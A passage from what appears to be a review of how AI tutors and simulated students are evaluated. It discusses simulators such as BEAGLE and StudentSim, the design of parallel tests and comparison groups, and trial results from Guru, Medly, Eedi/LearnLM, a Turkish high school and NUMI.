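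GPT-3.5 is an old model, but similar complaints have continued. In autumn 2025, fifteen trainee teachers practised on Josh, a simulated fifth-grader trying to find a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. They said Josh was sometimes "talking too much" or "being too smart" (*Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning*, 2026).

### A convincing novice and five tutors

*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) simulates a beginner who struggles with programming. A controller fitted to nine recorded student sessions decides when the simulated beginner plans, writes or debugs. One part of the system makes the plan and another writes the code, which keeps the model from correcting the mistakes it is supposed to make. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved a physics programming task every time, in about six steps. BEAGLE, running on the same model, solved it within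 30 steps in 10% of runs. When 71 people watched code develop and judged whether a student or BEAGLE had written it, they were right 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

Wang and colleagues then ran the simulated beginner ten times with each of four kinds of tutor and ten times without one. Each tutor gave help at the same five points.

| Tutor | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| Language model asked for brief, encouraging guidance | 5 of 10 |
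| Tutor that adjusts its support to estimated mastery and current errors | 4 of 10 |
| No tutor | 3 of 10 |
| Fixed hints triggered by error patterns | 3 of 10 |
| Tutor that targets the weakest estimated skill | 2 of 10 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that encouragement may work better than explicit diagnosis for simulated students, but say that the differences are not statistically significant. Of the 50 runs, 17 succeeded. If all five conditions had this 34% chance of success, the difference in success rate between two groups of ten runs would have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. Reliably distinguishing a true success rate of 50% from one of 40% would take nearly 400 runs per tutor, which is feasible with simulated students but impossible in most schools.

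More runs would still only measure how BEAGLE's simulated students respond to help. Its developers can block a skill, and the simulated beginner then regains it only after a tutor's hint targets it, never through practice alone. Real beginners sometimes work things out alone and sometimes ignore a well-aimed hint. The people who judged the code couldn't have noticed these differences, because they never compared how real and simulated students reacted to the same hint.

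### A chess tutor trained on a simulated player

*StudentSim* measures the response to help directly, but it uses an odd measure, which is how often the simulator reaches the correct answer after a mistake and some guidance. In chess, its simulators do so 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4 playing the student. They also predict a player's actual unaided move more often (51% against 23%). In mathematics, they predict the student's unaided answer only slightly more often (64% against 61%).

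To score perfectly on responsiveness, a simulated student must always benefit from good advice, which real students don't. For chess and mathematics, the developers had a language model write the guidance and paired it with the correct answer, so the training data don't show what the real player or pupil did after such advice. The simulator learns from these data that advice works, so its responsiveness score of 91% could be further from real players' behaviour than GPT-5.4's 72%.

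The project then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor saw a real player's bad move and wrote guidance, the simulator chose a new move, and a chess engine measured the improvement. Eight competitive players gave 74 sets of ratings without knowing which tutor had written the guidance.

| Training of the tutor | Messages without a misleading error | Guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
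|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| *StudentSim* as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with *StudentSim* is clearly the best-rated, but the two rewards differed in more than the simulated student used. The *StudentSim* reward also penalised wrong descriptions of the board and scored whether the message followed the intended teaching style. These additions target accuracy and personalisation, the two ratings that rose most. The rating for guidance, which they target less directly, rose only from 3.08 to 3.31.

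*StudentSim* credits the simulator with the whole gain because both additions require access to its internal activity, which a closed model like GPT-5.4 doesn't provide. That access is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that a more realistic student produces a better tutor. Retraining with the additions switched off would be a fairer comparison. Nobody tested whether players chose better moves afterwards without the tutor, so even the best result here is a rating of dialogue quality.

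### Five hazards

Adak and colleagues list five ways in which a simulated student can make a tutor look better than it is.

| Hazard | What it might look like | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fake confusion | The student says it is lost, then understands everything after one hint | How long real pupils' errors last |
| Leaked answers | The student has the solution in its instructions, or knew it already | What information it receives, and whether its success rate fits its supposed ability |
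| Leaked profile | The instructions say "likes diagrams", so any diagram produces success | Whether changing the profile changes behaviour in a believable way |
| Shared bias | The same or a related model plays the student and judges the tutor | Results with unrelated models, independent human judges and real students |
| Unrealistic learning | The student never gives up, rarely asks for help or learns too fast | Whole lessons with real pupils |

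Shared bias is particularly hard to spot from the results. Suppose a language model playing Tom does well whenever the tutor writes long, orderly explanations, and a judge from the same family of models rates such explanations highly. The student's gain and the judge's rating will then rise together and look like two independent pieces of evidence, but both may be poor evidence of how much a real Tom would learn.

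The chess project avoids part of this problem because an engine determines which move is better, regardless of how the moves are explained. Most school subjects have no equivalent tool for judging open-ended answers.

### Several student models, and real students

Researchers faced this problem before language models, when they used simple mathematical models of students to choose the order of exercises. In 2017 Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill proposed testing each teaching policy on several student models that make different assumptions. Under their rule, a developer should prefer policy A to policy B only if A does better with every model. A tutor that does better than its rival with a Llama student but worse with a student trained on Eedi chats would fail this test, sparing the developer a costly trial of a doubtful improvement.

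Agreement among student models is weaker evidence when they share a fault. A tutor could do well with five prompted language models that never give up, even if its questions would drive real pupils away. So the collection has to include student models built in quite different ways.

In 2019, the same three researchers reviewed experiments with real students, more than half of which found significant benefits from teaching policies developed with reinforcement learning. The approach worked best where ideas from psychology and the learning sciences limited what the policy could do. So optimising a teaching policy can help real learners, although studies that find no benefit are less likely to be published. These systems selected exercises and other activities, whereas a tutor that writes its own sentences has far more ways to exploit a faulty student model.

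With enough users, a developer can learn from real students instead. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) used data from a million students to assess 43,000 hints and other pieces of help, and to choose which to show after a wrong answer. This works for a fixed stock of hints that many students see, but an AI tutor may never write the same message twice. Such records could also provide the missing test of a simulator, which is whether it ranks the hints for an exercise in the same order as real students' results do. Neither BEAGLE nor *StudentSim* has passed such a test.

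## How to test learning with exercises the learner has not seen

Simulated students can't yet replace real pupils in a test of learning, but a test with real pupils can still be flawed. If a teacher gives a pupil an equation from yesterday's chat with the AI tutor, she may just remember the answer. If the teacher gives her a new equation that is much easier than the old one, she will seem to have learned something even if she hasn't.

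### Writing two equal tests

The test writer first has to define the skill narrowly enough that two teachers would agree on which exercises need it. "Understands algebra" is too vague. For Ana and Tom, the skill might be solving an equation with one bracket, on paper, when the answer is a whole number.

The test then needs at least two *parallel forms*, which are versions with different exercises that demand the same skill and are equally hard. A third form is useful for a delayed test. Part of two such forms might look like this:

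| What changes from the lesson | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 4(x + 3) = 28 | 6(x + 2) = 42 |
| Story | Three friends each buy a museum ticket and a $4 guide, and pay $57 in all. What does a ticket cost? | Six runners each pay an entry fee and $5 for a shirt, $150 in all. What is the fee? |
| Structure | 4(x + 1) = 2x + 14 | 5(x + 2) = 3x + 18 |

The first row tests near transfer. The second tests far transfer, as the cinema-ticket problem does, and the third has an x on each side of the equation, which Tom's lesson never covered. Researchers should report these rows separately and put several exercises in each, so that one odd exercise can't decide the result.

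A small change in the numbers can make one of two similar exercises harder. The equation 4(x + 3) = 30 looks parallel to 4(x + 3) = 28, but its answer is 4.5 instead of 4, and a pupil who gets a fraction may assume it is a mistake and start again.

*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) describes a way to produce new exercises in bulk. A language model names the skill a problem requires, such as modular arithmetic, and the procedure groups these names into broader categories. A model then writes problems in the same category with different stories and numbers, and a final check removes any that test another skill or have a wrong solution. None of these steps checks whether the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so a developer would still have to try them out to compare their difficulty.

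Researchers can check that two forms of a test are equivalent by giving both to pupils outside the trial, with half of them starting on form A. The spread of scores should be similar on both forms, as well as the average. For example, everyone might get half marks on form A, while half the pupils get full marks on form B and the rest get zero. The averages would match, but the forms would not be equivalent.

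Even then, form B might be 5 points easier than form A. If every pupil took A before the tutoring and B afterwards, the measured gains would all be 5 points too high. Half of each group should therefore take A first and half B first, as in *StudentBench*. The gains are then 5 points too high in one half and 5 points too low in the other, so the average is right.

### Giving the test

The test must be kept from the tutor and, ideally, written by someone who has not seen the tutor's lessons. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) reports a nine-week 2011 trial of Guru, a biology tutor that predates language models. The researcher who prepared the tests had the textbook and the list of topics and concepts, but never saw Guru's lessons and didn't know which topics each pupil would study with a tutor.

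Pupils can also leak the pre-test by typing its questions into the chatbot that evening. Researchers can search the transcripts for this, and it is another reason to use new exercises in the post-test.

Pupils then take the test without any AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) adds that researchers should state what other aids they allow. A test with notes measures different abilities from a test without them. Trattner's protocol tests whether AI fact-checkers improve people's own judgement, but most of it also applies to tutoring.

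Trattner suggests repeating the test after 7 to 14 days, and later still for tools that people use repeatedly. Some participants will not come back. In a fact-checking study Trattner describes, 474 of 552 returned after a median of eight days.

An immediate test can also change the result of the delayed one. Roediger and Karpicke found that recalling a passage is good practice, so pupils who take a test on Monday may remember more the following week than they otherwise would. Trattner warns that this could shrink, enlarge or even reverse the difference between groups, and that giving everyone a test of the same length does not rule this out. The protocol therefore randomly assigns some pupils in every group to skip the immediate test, and estimates the lasting effect from those pupils. Trattner does not measure how large the distortion usually is. Splitting the groups also requires more pupils,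 so a small study might do better without the immediate test.

### Comparison groups

Pupils improve between two tests for many reasons, including ordinary lessons and getting used to the test. A trial therefore needs a comparison group, and the choice of group determines what the trial can show.

| What the comparison group does for the same time | What it shows if tutored pupils score higher |
|---|---|
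| Something unrelated | The tutoring session taught them something |
| The same exercises alone, with answers to check | The conversation added something to practice |
| Reads worked solutions to similar problems | The conversation taught more than reading |
| Works with a human tutor | The AI tutor taught more than this kind of human tutor |

The measured effect depends heavily on the comparison group. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, summarise a 2014 review by Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper of older tutoring programs in colleges. Students who used the programs scored 0.86 SD higher than students who got no instruction, 0.37 SD higher than those who got ordinary teaching, and 0.25 SD lower than those who had a human tutor.

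Trattner gives an invented example of the same problem. Suppose people score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. Practising with AI was better than not practising, but no better than practising without AI.

In the Guru trial, each pupil served as their own comparison, because the tests also covered topics they had met only in class.

| Correct answers | Before | Straight after | One to two weeks later |
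|---|---|---|---|
| Topics studied with Guru | 41% | 64% | 55% |
| Topics studied with a human tutor | 43% | 63% | 56% |
| Topics studied only in class | 44% | 49% | 40% |

Compared with the pre-test, Guru's effect halved from 0.71 to 0.36 SD. Compared with the untutored topics, it hardly fell at all, from 0.50 to 0.45. Scores on the untutored topics dropped as well, perhaps because the delayed test was harder or because pupils had forgotten their lessons, and either would have lowered the scores on Guru's topics too. The comparison with untutored topics is therefore the better guide to how much of the benefit lasted. (Half of the delayed questions had appeared on an earlier test, though, so some of the correct answers may come from remembering the questions.)

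Learners spent about 35 minutes in a session with Guru but no extra time on the untutored topics. The trial is good evidence that the session helped, but it can't show that Guru was better than 35 minutes of exercises.

### A worked example

Suppose a school randomly assigns 100 pupils to an AI tutor and 100 to practice alone. All take a test on equations before and after, but 40 pupils in the tutor group never open the tutor.

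| | Pupils | Before | After | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice group | 100 | 40% | 56% | 16 points | 0.27 |
| Tutor group, everyone | 100 | 42% | 54% | 12 points | 0.21 |
| Tutor group, users only | 60 | 50% | 68% | 18 points | 0.36 |
| Tutor group, non-users | 40 | 30% | 33% | 3 points | 0.04 |

*Raw gain* is the score after minus the score before. It treats a rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 85% to 95% as equal, although the second may be much harder to achieve. *Normalised gain*, which Eduardo also uses to reward improvement in simulated students, is the share of the possible improvement that pupils achieved:

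normalised gain = (post − pre) / (1 − pre)

For the practice group, the normalised gain is (0.56 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.27. The formula exaggerates small changes near full marks. A pupil who drops from 19 out of 20 to 18 has a normalised gain of −1.

Most trials compare the groups' final scores and adjust for the pre-test:

adjusted difference = (difference in post-test) − b × (difference in pre-test)

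Here b is the average difference in post-test scores between pupils whose pre-test scores differ by one point. Setting b to 0 would compare final scores, and setting it to 1 would compare raw gains. When scores are equally spread on both tests, b equals the correlation between them, and Kulik and Fletcher found a median correlation of 0.60 in five studies. With b = 0.6, the adjusted difference is (54 − 56) − 0.6 × (42 − 40) = −3.2 points, so on this estimate the tutor group learned less.

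That is an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which includes everyone assigned to the tutor, whether or not they used it. Suppose the developer drops the 40 non-users, reasoning that a tutor can't help pupils who never open it. The adjusted difference becomes (68 − 56) − 0.6 × (50 − 40) = +6 points, so the tutor appears more effective.

The reversal happens because the pupils who used the tutor were keener. Suppose 60 pupils in the practice group were just as keen and rose from 48% to 72%, while the other 40 rose from 28% to 32%. Those 60 gained 24 points from practice alone, while the pupils who used the tutor gained only 18. In a real trial nobody can tell which practice pupils would have used the tutor, and adjusting for the pre-test does not fully correct for keenness. Dropping idle pupils from both groups doesn't solve the problem either, since a chatbot and a worksheet may put off different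 pupils.

Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, report this pattern in real data from Medly, an AI tutor for English pupils revising for science exams. The estimated benefit grew as the analysis kept only pupils who had answered at least 10, 20 and then 30 questions. They treat this increase as an idea for future trials and base their conclusion on all assigned pupils who took the final test.

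The difference of −3.2 points is also uncertain. If individual scores have an SD of 25 points, the margin of error with 100 pupils per group is about 5.5 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from −8.7 to +2.3. With 400 per group the margin would be 2.8. (These figures assume that the school assigns pupils one by one. Assigning whole classes usually takes many more pupils.)

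A developer also could not claim from the smaller trial that the tutor is as good as practice. Trattner recommends deciding in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and claiming equivalence only if the whole 90% interval falls within that limit in both directions. If the limit is 5 points, the interval must lie between −5 and +5, so an interval from −7.9 to +1.5 fails.

An easy test can reverse a result even when every pupil takes part. For example, there might be 10 easy and 10 hard exercises, and a class whose weaker half can't do any of the hard ones.

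| | Weaker pupils, easy exercises | Stronger pupils, easy exercises | Stronger pupils, hard exercises | Average gain, all 20 exercises | Average gain, easy exercises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 4 → 7 | 10 → 10 | 4 → 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Practice | 4 → 6 | 10 → 10 | 4 → 8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Practice produces better results than the tutor on the full test, but the tutor scores higher if the test includes only the easy exercises. The stronger pupils already had full marks on those exercises, so the test could not measure their progress. A pilot would show this problem before the trial, because too many pupils would get everything right.

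### Learning curves and knowledge tracing

Platforms that record every answer can also follow learning continuously. A *learning curve* shows how often pupils make a mistake the first time they meet a skill, the second time, and so on. The error rate often falls quickly and then more slowly, roughly as

error rate = a × n^(−b),

where n counts the exercises so far. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, pupils get 60% wrong on the first exercise, 42% on the second, 30% on the fourth and 20% on the ninth.

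*Knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in the 1990s, estimates whether an individual pupil has mastered a skill. Let P be the current estimate, s the chance that a pupil who knows the skill slips up, and g the chance that one who doesn't know it gets the answer right anyway. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes

P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g].

Suppose Ana starts at P = 0.40, with s = 0.1 and g = 0.2. A correct answer raises P to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The program then accounts for the chance that Ana learned the skill from the exercise itself. If that chance is 10%, P rises to 0.775. A second correct answer brings P to nearly 0.95, a common threshold for mastery.

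Now suppose Ana's tutor tells her the first step, so that a pupil who doesn't know the method still gets the answer right 90% of the time. Then g should be 0.9, and the formula gives 0.36/(0.36 + 0.54) = 0.40. This is the same probability as before she answered, so her right answer is no evidence that she knows the method. A program that still uses g = 0.2 would estimate that she is close to mastery after two such answers. Hints also distort the learning curve, because errors fall if the tutor gives more help on each successive exercise, even if pupils learn nothing.

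Many systems count an exercise as wrong if the pupil asked for a hint. This avoids mistaking the tutor's help for mastery, but it penalises pupils who only wanted to check their work. It also misses any help from a chatbot in another window. It is better to switch the tutor off for some exercises at random and draw the learning curve from those alone.

The order of the tasks with and without help has to be random. In the fact-checking study that Trattner describes, people using one version of the assistant judged four claims with its help and then four without. They got 88.6% right with help and 69.2% without, but tiredness could have caused some of the drop, and practice could have hidden a larger drop.

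*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial on Eedi that used the platform's own records to measure whether pupils succeeded on the next unit, which covered a new topic. Their success rate was 10.1 percentage points higher after help from LearnLM than after fixed hints (range 4.6 to 15.4). The measure takes almost no extra work, but it includes only pupils who went on to the next unit. A kind of help that kept struggling pupils going could therefore look worse, because their results would be counted.

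### Who writes the test

An unaided test measures learning much more directly than a rating does, but it is still a proxy. Kulik and Fletcher pooled 50 controlled evaluations of tutoring programs, all from before language models, and found that the programs' average advantage over ordinary teaching depended heavily on which test was used.

| Test | Evaluations | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the study | 38 | 0.73 SD |
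| Both kinds | 3 | 0.45 SD |
| Standardised | 9 | 0.13 SD |

One explanation is that people who know the tutor choose test questions that suit it, perhaps without noticing. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose tests reused exercises from the lessons, so pupils can't have reached 0.73 just by remembering answers. But a test can still share the tutor's wording, layout and usual problem types without reusing its exercises.

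The other explanation is that standardised tests are too broad to detect what pupils learned. Suppose a tutor teaches only equations with brackets. On a 20-question test of that skill, tutored pupils get five more right, and with an SD of 7 the effect is 5/7 = 0.71. A standardised test with 40 questions includes only four on brackets. If the pupils get one more of those right and the SD is 8, the effect is 1/8 = 0.13. The gain is a quarter of the bracket questions on both tests, and nobody taught to either test.

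Kulik and Fletcher lean towards this second explanation, since the standardised tests were mostly multiple-choice and did not stress the problem-solving that the programs taught. But those tests were also common in large school evaluations of one algebra program, Cognitive Tutor, so the studies differed in more than the kind of test. The three evaluations that used both kinds avoid this problem. They found effects of 0.99, 0.71 and 0.28 SD on the tests written for the study, and 0.36, 0.18 and 0.13 SD on the standardised ones. The gap is therefore real, but these averages can't show which explanation is right.

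Answers to individual questions are more informative. In *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, Gilbert and Soland (2026) analysed these answers for 54 outcomes from 32 education trials. The average effect was 0.10 SD on independent tests, and it was 0.14 SD higher on tests written by the trials' researchers.

Effects varied from question to question about half as much on independent tests as on the researchers' own tests. If independent tests gave low figures because only a few of their questions matched the teaching, effects on those tests should have varied a lot. Gilbert and Soland think it more likely that researchers pick questions they expect to respond to the teaching, but can't fully predict which ones will. Their evidence is only suggestive, because a program with little effect leaves less room for variation, and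 most of the trials supplied only one kind of test, so the two sets of results come mostly from different programs. The variation between questions also accounted for only about 15% of the gap between the two kinds of test.

One question can greatly change the effect a trial measures. In their data from a vocabulary trial, the average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect on the word "settle" was over 3 SD. The lessons had reportedly not taught that word directly. They also cite a trial in which leaving out one question cut the effect by 40%.

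Who runs or pays for the study also matters. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020) found larger effect sizes in studies commissioned by developers than in independent studies.

Kulik and Fletcher recommend using both kinds of test. The results should be analysed separately, which takes some planning. Olney and colleagues mixed questions from state exams with new ones, but couldn't analyse the two kinds separately because they were unevenly spread across topics and pupils. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* that education evaluations should report raw effects. In the bracket example, "five more right out of 20" and "one more right out of 40" are easier to interpret than standardised effect sizes of 0.71 and 0.13.

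### Readiness to learn something new

Both kinds of test usually give pupils one attempt, with nothing to consult and no feedback. In *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005) call this "sequestered problem solving" and argue that it does not measure an important result of education, being better prepared to learn the next thing.

They describe an experiment in which Kay Burgess asked fifth-graders and college students for a plan to increase the number of bald eagles in their state. Both groups' plans were unworkable, so that test showed no benefit from the college students' extra years of schooling. Burgess then asked what they would like to know. The fifth-graders asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles and what had caused the decline. The college students' questions are better,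 but that judgment is again a rating, and Burgess did not test whether those students would go on to learn more.

Schwartz and Martin studied ninth-graders learning statistics. One group tried to invent a way to compare scores from different distributions, while another learned and practised a standard method. Both groups later faced a problem that needed a new method. They did equally well when the test included no material explaining the method. When it did include such material, the group that had tried to invent a method did better, a benefit that an ordinary unaided test would have missed.

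An AI tutor's developer could copy this design. After the tutoring, half the tutored pupils and half the comparison group get a page that explains a new topic, such as the inequality 3(x − 2) < 12, and then everyone tries a similar inequality alone. If the page helps the tutored pupils more than the comparison group, the tutor has made them better at learning from the page. This design needs many more pupils than a simple test, because the result is a difference between two differences. It matters most for tutors that ask questions and let pupils struggle, since an ordinary test may not show what pupils gain from that.

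### Slow tests and fast models

The Medly trial took four weeks, although developers object that trials take so long that they end up testing an obsolete tutor. Pupils assigned to Medly did one activity of about 30 minutes a week, and the others spent the same time revising however they liked. A shared online platform assigned pupils at random and analysed the results, so teachers could run the trial in their own classes. The final test used new questions that were not in Medly. The tutored pupils averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the others 11.39, an effect of 0.33 SD (range 0.18 to 0.48).

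Running the trial quickly had drawbacks, however. Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, only 644 took the second. The control group lost 33.2% of its pupils and the Medly group lost 27.7%. If Medly did nothing for the missing pupils, and those missing from the two groups were otherwise alike, the effect across all pupils would be closer to 0.23. An AI marked the answers, but class teachers could change the marks and may have known which pupils had used Medly. Harrison and colleagues call the result provisional and propose repeating such trials with other pupils and later versions of Medly.

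They also point out that a new language model doesn't make the tutor entirely new. Its way of giving practice and feedback may stay the same for years, and evidence about that goes out of date more slowly. A repeat trial can check whether the old result still holds, provided the test and the comparison group stay the same.

Quick trials of this size can show whether a tutor is better than ordinary revision, but they are too small to show which of two similar versions is better. Developers will still need ratings and logs for that. If a trial includes a delayed test, the team must also wait a month for the results, although it can start on the next version in the meantime.

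Another objection is that tests don't measure motivation. A tutor that makes pupils enjoy mathematics might be worth more than one that teaches a little more per hour. Averaging scores over everyone assigned to a tutor, including pupils who don't use it, captures part of this. Suppose tutor A raises users' scores by 0.4 SD but only a quarter of pupils use it, while tutor B raises users' scores by 0.2 SD and three quarters use it. The average effect is 0.10 SD for tutor A and 0.15 SD for tutor B.

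That works only if pupils are free to stop using the tutor. When a teacher supervises every session, a dull tutor gets as much use as an interesting one. A short trial also can't show whether pupils choose more mathematics next year. Trattner suggests recording how often people give up and whether they are willing to continue after difficulty. Usage logs measure this poorly, since a pupil may return every day just to get the homework done. Offering pupils an optional hard problem without the tutor, and recording who tries it and for how long, would be more informative.

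## Experiments that test learners without the tutor soon afterwards

Most experiments that test learners without the AI do so within an hour of the tutoring, and only a few wait a week. These tests come too soon to show much about lasting skill, but they can show whether learners do any better once the tutor is gone.

### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils worked on practice problems and took an exam alone, without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

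Some classes practised with only their course books and notes. Others had a plain chatbot, GPT-4 with instructions to help with the current problem. The rest had a hint tutor that ran on the same model. Its instructions were to give hints and never the full solution, and they included teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

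| | Practice, with any help | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with books and notes, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The hint tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores unchanged.

Pupils seem to have copied from the plain chatbot. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. On problems where its reasoning was often wrong, pupils scored lower in practice but not measurably lower on the matching exam problem. If they had studied a wrong method, they would probably have used it again in the exam.

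The hint tutor's result matters more for judging AI tutors than the plain chatbot's, because copying unsurprisingly teaches little. The hint tutor had correct solutions and asked pupils to show their work, and its pupils had by far the best practice scores. They also sent it more messages than pupils sent the plain chatbot, and more of their conversations consisted entirely of real attempts and requests for help. The hint tutor was the best of the three ways to practise when judged by handover, engagement or success on the tutored problems, but pupils who used it did no better on the exam than those who used a textbook.

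The trial was large enough to rule out more than a small benefit. The estimated effect on exam scores was −0.4 points, with a margin of about 2.5 points. If even a tenth of the 36-point gain in practice had carried over, exam scores would have risen by 3.6 points, which is outside that range. Pupils with the hint tutor still believed they had done significantly better on the exam, and those with the plain chatbot did not notice that they had done worse.

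The comparison group also practised, so the unchanged score means only that the conversation added nothing measurable to practice with a book. One possible reason is that the tutor suggests ideas that pupils have to think of alone in the exam. For example, in a problem about parallel lines, the tutor is instructed to start by asking a pupil who has made no progress what they know about the slopes of parallel lines. That question would score well on many rubrics, but it also reveals that the pupil should use slopes. Bastani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

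The main weakness is that the exam came minutes after practice, when easy practice tends to look more effective than it is, so a later exam might have been worse for both chatbots. A later exam might also have favoured the hint tutor, if working through hints helps memory. The plain chatbot was also far less accurate than current models. A pupil who copies from a more accurate chatbot would get higher practice scores, but there is no obvious reason to expect better exam scores.

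### Ten minutes with an assistant that has the answers

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three similar experiments on American adults recruited online. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The other group worked alone. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

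| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group / control | Skipped: AI group / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 16-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could reach three by asking the assistant. This rule and an attention check together removed 41 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The repeat experiment replaced the practice-problem rule with a pre-test taken without AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points, or 0.19 SD.

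The evidence that AI makes people give up is also weaker than the title suggests. In the repeat, the difference in skipping could easily be chance (p = 0.24). It was clearer in the reading experiment, where an answer given in under five seconds also counted as a skip. But people may have skipped problems there because they were annoyed at losing a useful assistant without warning, and there was no penalty for skipping. A pupil preparing for an exam might react differently. None of the three experiments tested people again later, so they can't show whether the reluctance lasts more than a few minutes.

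In the repeated fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%.

The people who chose hints over answers may have differed from the others to begin with, so their results don't show that asking for hints protects learning. The people who had the assistant and never used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group. Both groups practised alone, so ignoring the assistant can't have caused the gap. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more determined from the start, although the short pre-test found no significant difference.

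### The same correction, a different next topic

Whereas Bastani and colleagues compared chatbots with practice alone, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* compares an AI tutor with human tutors. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15 and from five British schools, used the Eedi platform in May and June 2025. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received help and then tried the same question again. Some pupils always got fixed hints. For the rest, the platform randomly assigned each session to either a human tutor working alone or messages drafted by LearnLM.

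| Help | Right on the same question | Right on at least one try after the help | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hints | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Pupils were about equally likely to correct their mistake with LearnLM as with a human tutor. More than nine in ten succeeded with either, which left little room for a difference. A noticeable difference appeared only in the next unit, where pupils faced a new topic without help, so a developer who measured only corrected mistakes would have missed it.

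The 5.5-point difference on the next unit is uncertain, with a range from −1.4 to +12.4. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives a 93.6% probability that LearnLM sessions were better. That is encouraging, but the human tutors may well have been just as good.

LearnLM also worked under supervision. Seventeen expert tutors took turns approving, editing or rewriting each message before a pupil saw it. They approved 74.4% of its 3,617 drafts unchanged. Of the edits, 44.3% adjusted the pace and 19.5% changed the tone. Tutors often adjusted the pace because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had run out of patience. "Quite often the students just got frustrated," one tutor said. Without supervision, some of those pupils might have stopped answering. The trial therefore compares a human tutor with a human tutor who edits an AI's drafts, and can't show how LearnLM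 would do by itself.

The supervision could also have made the difference look smaller. The same tutors worked in both kinds of session, and three of the five the researchers interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts. If they applied this when tutoring alone, the human sessions would have improved too.

### Three right answers in a row

Schools could try to prevent copying with a *mastery rule*, which might require a pupil to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A pupil who gets the tutor to do one problem still faces the next, so the rule should give the pupil a reason to understand the help.

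In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In March 2026, 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 spent a class period on a mathematics platform called NUMI, and 6,327 of them took a test about a week later. The platform randomly assigned each pupil to have an AI tutor or not, to face the mastery rule or not, and to practise one of two topics.

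This comparison is demanding for the AI tutor because pupils without it had the same videos and exercises, and saw a worked solution after each mistake. Pupils with the tutor could ask for help with the first step, and after a mistake it took them through the solution with questions. As in the trial of the biology tutor Guru, the test also covered material that pupils had not practised, because everyone answered two questions on each topic.

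Among pupils without AI, those under the mastery rule completed 4.6 more questions in the first exercise than the average of 5.2 for those without the rule. The rule also raised the share who got three right in a row from about 30% to 58%. A week later, pupils under the rule did no better than those without it.

Chance can produce much of such a rise. A pupil who learns nothing and has a 40% chance of getting each question right has a 14% chance of getting three in a row right within five questions, and a 31% chance within ten. Some pupils certainly did learn, or the platform's practice would have had no effect, but a streak is poor evidence of learning when pupils can keep trying until they get one.

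The AI tutor slowed pupils down and helped them recover from mistakes. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after an error. They also needed about one attempt fewer to reach a correct answer, but took nearly three minutes longer to do so. Some of the improvement on the next question comes from help with its first step. These figures compare only pupils who made mistakes, and the tutor affected which pupils did.

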